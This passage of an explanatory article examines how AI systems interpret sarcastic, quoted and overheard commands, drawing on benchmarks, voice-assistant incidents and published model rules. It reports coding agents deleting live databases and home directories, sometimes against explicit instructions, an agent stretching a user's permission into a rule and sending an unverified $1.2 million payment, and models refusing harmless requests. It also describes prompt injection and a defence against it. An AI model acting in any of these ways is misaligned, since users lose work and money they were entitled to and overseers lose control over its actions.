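- The air conditioning is giving them some needed cool.
- He has remembered his wife's birthday.

The best models of the time did well on several tasks but struggled with irony. When Hu and colleagues removed the stories and left only the remarks, both people and models lost more accuracy on irony than on any other task.

Newer models do much better. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested GPT-4o on the English items. It got 69% of the irony questions right when it had to answer at once and 86% when it reasoned step by step. With a short summary of Grice's theory in its instructions, it got 92%, about the same as people score. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, adapted irony items for Slovene, and GPT-5 scored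 96% to 97% on them.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on the same kind of short story and on dialogue from a sitcom. In one sitcom item, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil on him, and the correct interpretation is that he hates the idea. The table shows some of the models' English irony scores.

| | Short stories | Sitcom dialogue |
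|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% | 35% |
| Ten native speakers | not tested | 85% |

The strongest model therefore does at least as well as people on ironic statements, but small models, which a company might choose because they are cheap to run, often fail.

The high scores may overstate how well the models interpret new remarks. Brglez and Vintar warn that the original items may have been in the models' training data. Cao and colleagues changed the names in the sitcom scenes but kept the wording, so those lines could have been in the training data too. Multiple choice also makes the task easier because the right meaning is already listed, whereas a program responding to the manager would have to work it out without a list.

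Indirect requests are easier than irony in this format. In one item, a woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband, who is about to leave, "Are you going out?" GPT-4o answered 93% of such questions correctly without reasoning first, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 97%.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about imperatives. Together, Hu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues print twelve sample items about what a speaker meant, and none of the speakers uses an imperative. Neither paper reports how many commands its full set contains. Hyperbole isn't among the eight phenomena in Cao and colleagues' benchmark, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested it only with statements.

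When models get irony wrong, they usually take it literally. In the short stories, more than 84% of the eight models' wrong answers on irony were the literal option. This is partly because the other wrong options are often absurd, like the wife's birthday. The sitcom results allow a fairer comparison, since people answered the same questions:

| Share of irony errors that were literal | Models | People |
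|---|---|---|
| English sitcom | 54% | 45% |
| Chinese sitcom | 76% | 15% |

The gap in Chinese is large, but the figure for the ten Chinese speakers is only a rough guide because they made so few mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that telling models to consider what the speaker was thinking reduced their share of literal errors, while general instructions to reason step by step slightly increased it.

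A non-literal command may sometimes have no single right interpretation. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, passive aggression and other indirect talk at work, at home and in other settings. Human annotators agreed only slightly more than chance, with agreement scores between 0.06 and 0.25 depending on the type of indirect talk. If people disagree this much about what a speaker means, a model that matches the majority could still be wrong about a particular speaker.

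### From interpretation to action

A model that recognises a good response won't necessarily produce one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the two abilities in 14 models. It gives the example of the question "How old is the current king of France?", where recognising "There is no king of France" as a good answer is fairly easy but coming up with it is harder. Many of the models were much better at judging responses than at producing them, and success at judging an item didn't reliably predict success at answering it. The study had no sarcastic items, but its results are a reason not to assume that a model that scores 97% on irony would respond well to the manager.

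Two other studies tested requests whose wording differs from the user's real need. In *XYBench* (2026), users ask for the wrong thing because they misunderstand their problem, and models scored well below humans, who scored 79%. *AURA* (2026) used 100 queries that did not directly state what the user needed to know. A literal reading covered 22% of these needs, an ordinary tool-using agent covered 73%, and an agent that first inferred the user's intent covered 80%.

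In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing non-literal commands. They rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles while keeping the task the same. For example, "Delete Nadia's last email" might become a remark that Nadia's last email doesn't need to be there any more. Two of the researchers checked whether 120 rewrites still asked for the same thing, and they agreed on every one.

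GPT-5.6 Terra then tried to carry out the requests on two benchmarks. ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent must make every required tool call and no incorrect ones. WorkBench has 90 email tasks and gives the agent 26 tools.

| Wording | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original success rate | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Change when indirect | −22.4 points | −10.7 points |
| Change when formal | −13.9 points | −12.2 points |
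| Change when frustrated, stressed or urgent | −8.7 points (not significant) | −8.5 points |

The indirect and formal requests mainly made the agent do too little. On ToolTalk, indirect wording reduced the share of required calls the agent made by 11.3 percentage points but didn't significantly change its rate of incorrect actions. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent used no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%.

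This result suggests that an agent can miss a request that a chatbot would interpret correctly in a multiple-choice test. But the speakers in Chen and colleagues' study always wanted the task done, so doing nothing always counted as a failure. With the manager's sarcastic command, doing nothing would be right, so an agent that stalls at unusual wording would pass without recognising the sarcasm. A good test would need sincere and sarcastic versions of the same command.

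Other benchmarks contain parts of such a test. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gives computer-using agents dangerously ambiguous instructions from a busy user, and the agent should not guess what the user means. The instructions have a neutral workplace tone by design, which rules out angry sarcasm. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) has more than 6,000 spoken requests for tool-using assistants. Its categories include choosing tools, using several in order and refusing harmful requests, but not sarcasm or exaggeration.

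*ParaS2S* (2025) comes closer to covering sarcastic users. It tests whether models that converse by voice respond to how something is said. For the sarcasm items, its designers asked for remarks to an assistant that look cheerful in writing but could be sarcastic when spoken, such as "Wow, you're really on top of things today!" In another example, the user praises the assistant's confidence and asks whether to hit "apply" or check the details first. However, the model only has to reply, not take actions such as deleting files.

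### Hearing sarcasm or danger that isn't there

Models can also detect sarcasm where there is none. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) tested two speech-processing models in English and Mandarin. The models tended to classify expressive speech as sarcastic, even though the sarcastic recordings didn't generally sound expressive. Changing only the pitch and pauses of recordings made the models wrongly report sarcasm up to 60% of the time. An assistant with this bias might ignore a sincere order because the speaker sounded excited.

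About half the recordings in that study were sarcastic, far more than an assistant would encounter in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 80% of sarcastic commands and wrongly flags 20% of sincere ones. If half of 1,000 commands are sarcastic, it flags 500, of which 400 are sarcastic. If only 10 are sarcastic, it flags 206, of which 8 are sarcastic. In the second case, a detector that looks useful on a balanced benchmark would be wrong about 96% of the commands it flagged.

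Models can also refuse a harmless request because it contains a dangerous-sounding word. The usual test for this is XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), it pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill a process", with prompts that really are unsafe. Killing a process means stopping a running program, so a model that refuses to explain how has reacted to the verb rather than the meaning of the request.

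*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that a small change to the examples in a model's instructions can cause or remove this error. The model refused harmless requests when the examples contained an explicit refusal, but it explained how to kill a Python process when they gave only the reasons for refusing.

Models from 2024 and early 2025 still made this kind of mistake fairly often. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that eight models refused an average of 12.1% of XSTest's safe prompts, with rates ranging from 7.2% for a small Mistral model to 17.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the paper's own harder set of harmless prompts, the average was 40.7%. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which also counted partial refusals, OpenAI's o1 refused 7% of XSTest's safe prompts and Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 6%.

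A low refusal rate on safe prompts isn't enough by itself. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of the safe prompts but complied with 41% of the unsafe ones. A model in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76% of the unsafe ones. Both are research models, so the newest commercial models may do better. XSTest also measures only whether a model answers, so a good score doesn't show that an agent would stop the right process.

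## Overheard, quoted and reported commands

A program can interpret a command correctly and still be wrong to carry it out, because the speaker was talking to someone else. Voice assistants pick up the orders people give their children, the arguments they retell and the films they watch. Programs that process email and web pages come across imperatives that other people wrote for other readers.

### Using a command and mentioning one

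Sperber and Wilson drew on the distinction between using words and mentioning them to explain irony, and the same distinction applies to commands. Someone who quotes, reports or discusses "Order a dollhouse" is mentioning the words, not using them to give a command.

| What the hearer hears | What is going on | Should the hearer order a dollhouse? |
|---|---|---|
| "Order a dollhouse." | the speaker is giving the hearer a command | yes, if the speaker has the right to ask |
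| "She said 'order a dollhouse'." | the speaker is quoting someone's command | not for this reason alone |
| "She told me to order one." | the speaker is reporting a command that he received | no, it was his job |
| "Order a dollhouse," in a film | an actor is pretending to command another character | no |

The report in the third row is the easiest to recognise, because "to order" is no longer an imperative. The quotation keeps the imperative, and since quotation marks can't be heard in speech, the hearer has to rely on "she said". The line in the film may have no such cue, because the actor can say exactly what a real customer would say, in the same tone.

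The hearer therefore needs to know who is speaking, to whom, and on whose behalf. An assistant who tells a toyshop "My manager says to order a dollhouse" is only reporting a command, but the shop should act on it because he speaks for a customer. A six-year-old who says "Order a dollhouse" to the right shop is giving a command herself, but she has no authority to spend her parents' money.

### Commands from the television

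A six-year-old in Texas asked for a dollhouse through an Amazon Echo, a speaker that people control by talking to its assistant, Alexa. According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), she said, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" Her parents received a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies.

When a San Diego television station covered the story in January 2017, the presenter Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." Viewers complained that their Echos had reacted. Reports differ on whether the devices completed any purchases. Fortune (2017) wrote of erroneous purchases, while The Register reported that, according to the station, the devices had tried to place orders.

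Patton's words, "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", were a statement about the past, but they sound almost the same as the command "Alexa, order me a dollhouse". Both the devices and The Register's headline writer turned the statement into the command.

The security researcher Stephen Cobb told the station that the devices didn't recognise a specific voice, so a child or a guest could order something by accident (Fox 13, 2017). This explains the girl's purchase better than it explains how the devices responded to the broadcast, because Patton was talking to viewers, not to Alexa. An Echo that could recognise its owner's voice would still have ignored him.

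A few months later, Burger King triggered devices on purpose with a television advertisement. An actor asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, and viewers' Google Home speakers began reading out the Wikipedia article on the burger. Google soon stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement.

In 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon explained that the device had misheard a word as "Alexa" and later talk as a request to send a message. When it asked aloud who should receive the message, it misheard part of the conversation as a name, and when it asked for confirmation, it misheard another part as "right".

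| Case | Was anyone talking to the device? | Could that person speak for the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| The girl in Texas | yes | no, she was a child using her parents' account |
| The San Diego presenter | no | no |
| The Burger King actor | yes | no |
| The Portland couple | no | yes, but they hadn't asked for anything |

### Where a quoted command gets through

A voice assistant typically handles a command in several steps, and a quoted command can get through any of them.

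1. **Wake word.** The speaker listens for a word such as "Alexa". It can't tell whether someone is calling the assistant or talking about it, so Patton's sentence passes.
2. **Check for speech addressed to the device.** Some assistants estimate whether the person was talking to the device or to someone else. Patton's sentence should fail here, but an actor who addresses the assistant by name may pass.
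3. **Transcription.** The program turns the sound into text. It may lose the *d* in "ordered", and it has no reliable way to add quotation marks.
4. **Intent.** The program matches the text to something it can do. "Order" and "dollhouse" point to shopping, especially if the transcript has lost the words "I love the little girl, saying".
5. **Action.** The assistant charges the account linked to the device, whoever spoke. If it asks for confirmation first, it has to listen again, and the same background talk can answer.

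Errors are hard to correct later because each step mostly works with what the previous one passed on. If the transcript contains only "Alexa, order me a dollhouse", even a program that interprets it perfectly will order a dollhouse. Later steps could detect the mistake if they also received the recording, the surrounding sentences and an estimate of who was speaking.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

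Many accidental activations don't involve a command or even the wake word. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes a test of 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers, using television shows, news and other recordings. The researchers also searched a pronouncing dictionary for words that sound only slightly different from a wake word. They found hundreds of accidental triggers. Earlier researchers had found that "cocaine noodles" could pass for "OK Google".

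The hundreds of triggers show that the problem isn't confined to one manufacturer, but they don't measure how often a speaker will wake in a normal week, because a search for likely triggers will find phrases that nobody says in ordinary conversation. Counts from ordinary listening also depend on the method. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues published preliminary findings on these misactivations in early 2020, then replaced them in July after improving their analysis (*When Speakers Are All Ears*, 2020).

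Accidental activations have also led to lawsuits. In 2019, owners of Google devices sued, alleging that Google Assistant had recorded people when nobody had said "Hey Google" or pressed a button. Some objected to receiving advertisements after these "false accepts", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). A federal judge gave the $68 million settlement final approval on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims, according to Rijo's *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026). Buyers of the devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people claiming over recorded conversations about $2 to $10.

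Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle similar claims about its Siri assistant, and a judge approved the settlement in 2025. It covers people whose private conversations Apple obtained through "an unintended Siri activation" between September 2014 and the end of 2024, according to Courthouse News. Google denied wrongdoing and Apple admitted none, so the settlements don't establish how often either assistant activated by mistake.

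### Detecting who the speaker is talking to

Researchers call the check in the second step device-directed speech detection. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) presents a detector small enough to run on the device itself, and gives these results when it uses sound alone:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of accepted speech that was for the device | 89% |
| Share of speech for the device that it accepted | 83% |
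| Speech between people that it took to be for the device | 3.8% |
| False triggers in ordinary conditions | 2.1% |
| False triggers with a television on | 7.8% |

The television made false triggers almost four times as common. Adding a camera raised the detector's F1 score from 0.86 to 0.95, but most people probably don't want a camera in every room just to set a timer by voice.

Even with an error rate of 3.8%, a detector can accept many remarks meant for someone else, because people talk to each other much more than they talk to a smart speaker. Suppose a family says 1,000 things to each other in a day and 50 to the device. The detector would accept about 38 of the remarks to each other and 41 or 42 of those to the device, so nearly half of what it accepted would be meant for someone else. Requiring a wake word as well would remove most of those 38, since the family rarely says "Alexa"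 to one another, but it wouldn't help with a television item about Alexa.

Designers can also make a detector stricter, but it will then ignore more real commands. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the detector wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speech equally often. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) uses this measure, but also plots the errors at other settings because a single number gives little information about them. The setting where the two error rates are equal isn't necessarily the best one for a product. An assistant that plays a song by mistake does little harm, so it can accept doubtful speech more readily than one that spends money.

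Even a perfect detector would have accepted the Texan girl's request, because she was talking to the device. Recognising her voice might have helped, but only if the assistant also had a record that she wasn't allowed to buy things.

### Commands inside emails and files

Programs that work with text still have to determine whose command they are reading, even though they have quotation marks to help and no sounds to interpret. Suppose a manager asks her email assistant to summarise a colleague's message, which includes the line "Delete the old invoices before Friday." The colleague is ordering or asking the manager to do this, not the assistant. The assistant should mention the line in its summary without deleting the invoices.

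This is harder for a language model than for most software. Other programs can keep instructions and data in separate parts of memory and block anything stored as data from running. A language model receives the manager's request and the colleague's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. "Delete" gets the same embedding whether the manager wrote it to the assistant or the colleague wrote it to the manager, so the model has to use the surrounding text to tell the two cases apart.

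Developers can put markers around the email or tell the model that the email is only data. Both help the model infer which text is data and which is instructions, but neither stops it from acting on commands in the email. Some people exploit this by planting instructions in material that a model will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. A model can also mistake a command in an honest email for an instruction to itself.

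Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tried changing the embeddings instead. Their method leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and gives every pair a quarter turn:

**(a, b) → (−b, a)**

A word in the email then has different numbers from the same word in the manager's request, so the model can tell the two apart from the start. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, the values that training adjusts, but the model still needs some training to learn what the difference means.

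To measure separation, the researchers used 9,160 pairs of instructions and data. They added an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to either the instructions or the data and compared the model's responses. For example, if the task is to summarise a letter, the probe might be a request to name the capital of France. A model scores well if it answers the probe when the probe is among the instructions but not when it is in the letter. A model that ignored every probe would score badly.

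Zverev and colleagues compared their rotation method with ordinary versions of six models. Rotation raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little change in the models' performance on ordinary tasks. The ordinary versions already had special markers and a written explanation of which text was data, so these aids hadn't been enough. A rival method, which adds a learned set of numbers to the embeddings of data, didn't consistently improve separation.

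The researchers also measured how often planted instructions succeeded, on average across the models:

| Test | Ordinary models | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

None of the models had received special safety training, so the improvement probably comes from the rotation itself. Planted instructions still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases on the StruQ tests. The models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the largest commercial models, whose developers also train them to resist such instructions. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that none of the models it tested reliably separated instructions from data, and that rewording the prompt or training the models further didn't solve the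 problem.

The method works only if the software can identify in advance which text is data. An email program usually can, because it fetched the message itself. If the manager copies the colleague's message into a chat window and types her request above it, the software receives both as her words.

### What the published rules say

AI companies have published documents that describe how their models should treat commands in quoted material. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then those from users. Quoted text, attached files, images and tool output have "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

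This is close to the distinction between use and mention, except that punctuation and file formats mark the quoted text instead of phrases like "she said". OpenAI acknowledges that people sometimes paste text into a message without quotation marks. The model should then try to work out where the pasted text begins and ends, and treat it as quoted.

The rule is only a default because users often want a model to follow written instructions. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI says an AGENTS.md file in the assistant's working folder is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in the user's downloads, and that the assistant shouldn't trust a random web page at all.

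A user or developer can also give quoted text authority over only some things. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to follow a customer's quoted preferences only about style. The customer wants every reply to end with a thank-you and wants any shipping discount he asks for. When he asks for free shipping, the assistant should refuse but still thank him. A rule to obey all quoted commands, or one to ignore them all, would get one of these requests wrong.

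Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Other people can take part in a conversation without being principals, such as the other party when Claude translates for someone. If the other party says "Cancel the booking", Claude's job is to translate the sentence.

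Documents, search results and emails aren't principals either. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take into account that it contains them, but shouldn't follow them directly. Likewise, when one copy of Claude gives work to others, those copies should treat its messages as instructions, but it should treat what they send back as information.

Anthropic also says that if a user's message includes text supposedly from the operator, and nothing confirms this, Claude should normally trust the text no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request for more caution. For example, if the operator has allowed swearing and the unverified text tells Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user asked.

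These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. The documents also leave difficult judgements to the model, such as whether a user has read the text she pasted. When the source of an instruction is unclear and acting on it could have serious consequences, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards asking first.

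Under both companies' rules, the assistant in the invoice case should summarise the email without deleting anything. If the manager then writes "Do what he asks", she has made the colleague's command her own, and the assistant has an order to delete the old invoices.

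## When a software agent should act, ask or do nothing

An agent can misunderstand what a person wants even when she is the right person to give the command and is addressing the agent. The potential damage depends on what the agent can do. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer, can delete thousands of files in seconds, and several have deleted the wrong ones.

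### What wrong deletions have cost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when he found his database empty. According to Hackaday, his written instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", but the agent still ran a command that wiped the database. Amjad Masad of Replit called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating the databases that agents work on from live ones.

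Later that year, a Greek photographer lost the contents of a whole drive. Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* reports that Google's Antigravity agent ran a command meant to clear one project's cache on the root of the drive instead. The photographer had turned on a mode that lets the agent run commands without approval. He had copies of most of the files elsewhere.

In December 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the command, which named three project folders and then "~/", the shorthand for the user's home directory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made a similar mistake. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the model had tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder, and then deleted the real one (quoted in Willison, 2026).

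In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with login credentials while working on software for PocketOS, which manages data for car rental companies. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, guessing that only a test copy used it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, and destroyed the live database. The company had to go back to a three-month-old backup, its founder said in Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession*.

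The reported causes are wrong paths, guesses and agents going beyond their instructions. None of these users was being sarcastic, so the cases show how much damage a wrong deletion can do, but not how often agents misread sarcasm. A brief search found no documented case of an agent carrying out a sarcastic or exasperated command literally. Such cases could still exist, because someone who had typed "Go ahead, delete everything" might not want to publicise it, and the log would look like an agent following an ordinary order.

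Some explanations also come from the agents themselves. The PocketOS agent wrote a long confession, but Gizmodo's writer doubts that a chatbot can say who is at fault for a major mistake it has just played a part in. The stray "~/" is better evidence because it was in the command itself.

### A rule for acting or asking

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. Let p be the probability that the user means the order, L the loss if the agent acts and she didn't mean it, and c the cost of asking her. Acting costs nothing if she meant it and L if she didn't, so its average cost is (1 − p) × L. Asking costs c either way, provided that she gives a correct answer. The agent should therefore ask rather than act when:

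**(1 − p) × L > c**

Suppose the angry manager says "Go ahead, delete everything" to an agent, and answering a question would take her half a minute. If the agent only moves files to the trash, she could put them back in two minutes, so it should ask unless it is at least 75% sure that she means it. If the agent erases the files permanently, and replacing them would take 40 hours of work, it should ask unless it is more than 99.98% sure.

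The agent can also do nothing, which is a mistake if the order was real. Let M be the loss from ignoring a real order. Doing nothing then costs p × M on average. If the manager would lose ten minutes before she noticed and repeated herself, the average costs in minutes are:

| Probability that she means it | Act, files go to the trash | Act, files erased for good | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
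| 90% | **0.2** | 240 | **0.5** | 9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,200 | **0.5** | 5 |
| 2% | 1.96 | 2,352 | 0.5 | **0.2** |

In the top row, the agent should act if it can use the trash and ask if it can't. In the middle row, it should ask in both cases. In the bottom row, it should do nothing, because she was almost certainly being sarcastic and even a question would waste her time.

All these numbers are invented, and p is the hardest to estimate. An agent would need to be right about such commands thousands of times in a row to justify a claim of 99.98%, and nobody has shown that any agent can judge tone that well. In practice, an agent following the rule should ask before any damaging deletion that it can't reverse, unless the user has already made clear exactly what she wants deleted.

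The rule also makes sarcasm less of a problem. Checking a file name does no harm, so an agent told "Do feel free to check the file name first" can check it without knowing whether the speaker was being sarcastic.

### Defaults for each kind of imperative

The same reasoning gives a starting point for each of the uses of imperatives, which other evidence can then change.

| Use | Example | Default | When to do something else |
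|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | "Please don't crash during my talk." | do nothing | treat it as a request if the agent controls the outcome |
| Threat | "Delete one more file and I'm cancelling my subscription." | don't do the thing named | ask, if the current task requires it |
| Permission | "Sure, clear the cache if you like." | act if it helps, and only on what she named | ask before going further |
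| Advice | "To free up space, empty the trash." | follow it if it serves a task the user has set | ask if the step is irreversible |
| Sarcasm | "Go ahead, delete everything." | stop, and ask what to put right | do it if it is also a harmless request |
| Exaggeration | "Throw all of this out." | do the part she clearly wants | list doubtful items and ask |
| Quotation | "He said, 'Delete the old invoices.'" | report or discuss it | act if the user adopts the command |

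The default for a threat, which is to do nothing, is the easiest to justify. If the agent wrongly holds back, the user can repeat her request, and she has already said that deleting another file will make her angry.

Agents tend to interpret permission too broadly. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write notes for their own later use. A user who was tired of confirming small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, told the agent not to keep asking. The researchers then gave the agent's notes to the same model in a new session, with simulated tasks that had much higher stakes and where a check would have revealed a problem.

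Without notes, the models acted without the check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of trials and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. One agent turned "go ahead, no need to check with me" into a rule against asking for confirmation and later sent a payment run worth $1.2 million to an unverified account. Raters judged 93% of 599 notes broader than what the user had said.

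The user had given real permission, so no test for sarcasm would have helped. People usually understand the limits of a permission, so someone who hears "Sure, open it" about a window doesn't conclude that he may open the safe. Keeping the original conversation instead of a note usually reduced unsafe actions, but they still occurred in 10% to 60% of trials. The error therefore lies partly in how the models write down a permission and partly in how they apply it.

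### Looking before asking

An agent can sometimes settle a doubt without interrupting anyone. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, start from the linguistic idea that a request takes certain things for granted. "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is only one. In their view an agent may act only if, for each such assumption, one of these holds:

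- The agent has seen that it is true.
- The user has settled it in answer to a question.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while she can still undo the action.

One test of this used a search tool that sometimes showed one matching record but indicated that there were two. The 18 older agents that reliably acted when there was only one record went ahead in 65% of these trials on average. When the tool displayed both records, the figure fell to 24%. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record and never acted. But when the tool showed only the first match, with no indication of another, they acted in at least 93% of trials. Caution can't help an agent that has no sign of a problem, so tool designers have to provide part of the remedy.

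A user can also help by giving her reason for a deletion, because the agent can check it. When a user asked 27 older agents to delete a folder that the record showed had one item inside, they acted 67% of the time. When she added that the folder was empty, which the record contradicted, they acted 28% of the time.

Other agents have been less careful about when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no more likely to hold back correctly when the task would change something than when it only called for a report (58.5% against 61.8%). Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The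 newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that later ones check more.

### Prompts that nobody reads

The rule for asking depends on the user reading the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That could mean that nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. During a coding study, the researchers changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

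The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also used the result to argue for a product feature that replaces most prompts. Even so, the decline over a session is what we would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

To account for this, let q be the share of wrong actions that the user approves anyway. The average time lost by asking is then c + (1 − p) × q × L. If the manager is as careless as the testers, q is 0.864. If there is also a 50% chance that she means it, asking about a permanent deletion loses an average of 1,037 minutes, most of it from mistaken approvals. Doing nothing still loses five minutes and moving the files to the trash loses one, so a deletion people can reverse is better than a confirmation they click through.

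People do read some questions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans appear less often and invite people to disagree, so this doesn't show that a preview would have caught the dangerous commands. But it suggests that one question about what the agent is going to do is more useful than fifty about single commands. For the manager, the agent would list the files, with their number and dates, and tell her that she won't be able to get them back.

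*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a stricter kind of confirmation for customer-service agents. A separate program, not the agent, writes the question from the exact action and the current records. The customer's approval covers that action once, and the program has to ask again if the action or its consequences change. Answering a question about the reason for a cancellation doesn't count as approving it. This would prevent the error with the notes, but it would also mean more questions, which people may again stop reading.

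### Undo and narrow permissions

An agent's mistake does less harm if the user can undo it. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The mistake was as bad as many of the others, but he later recovered the files through Dropbox.

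An undo tool works only if the user knows that she needs it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a tool for reversing their actions, and those that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted despite a sign of a second record, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of cases. So an agent that relies on undo should also promptly tell the user what it has done.

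Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that can write only inside one project folder can't erase a home directory, however it interprets the user's words. Sottiaux said that the GPT-5.6 deletions mostly occurred when users had given the program full access and turned off such limits. Permission prompts are weaker protection. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a user who had left them on in Claude Code and still lost every file he owned, because the check didn't detect how much the command would delete before he approved it.

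Developers can also have a second program review each action. Anthropic's "auto mode" does this in Claude Code, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the reviewing program missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

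In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing program had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to a program, and the agent tried to overwrite the project's history. The problem is again one of scope, since the imperative was sincere and directed at the agent but didn't name what the agent went on to do.

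### What developers' rules say

Under Anthropic's instructions to the reviewing program, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. "Can we fix this?" also counts as a question, not a directive. That is stricter than ordinary conversation, where a colleague would usually take it as a request, but mistaking a request for a question only adds another message.

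Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults of an overcautious assistant. It also says that Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even if asked to.

OpenAI's published rules also leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents have to fill in details that users leave out, while carefully controlling the effects of their actions. The Model Spec itself tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. OpenAI lists misunderstanding the task and making a mistake in carrying it out as separate risks. The distinction is useful here because a question to the user could have prevented a misunderstanding,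 but she would probably have approved the clean-up that contained the stray "~/".

### The case for literal obedience

A user could reasonably prefer an agent that just does what she says, because she can predict what it will do and, if something goes wrong, find the sentence that caused it. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to clear rules, but acknowledges in its constitution that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate.

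In *Claude deleted my file*, Rowe (2026) describes how Claude overwrote one of his files and apologised. He concluded that the mistake was his, because Claude had done exactly what he authorised. He now requires explicit confirmation before it overwrites anything, and wonders how many reported AI blunders really come from vague instructions.

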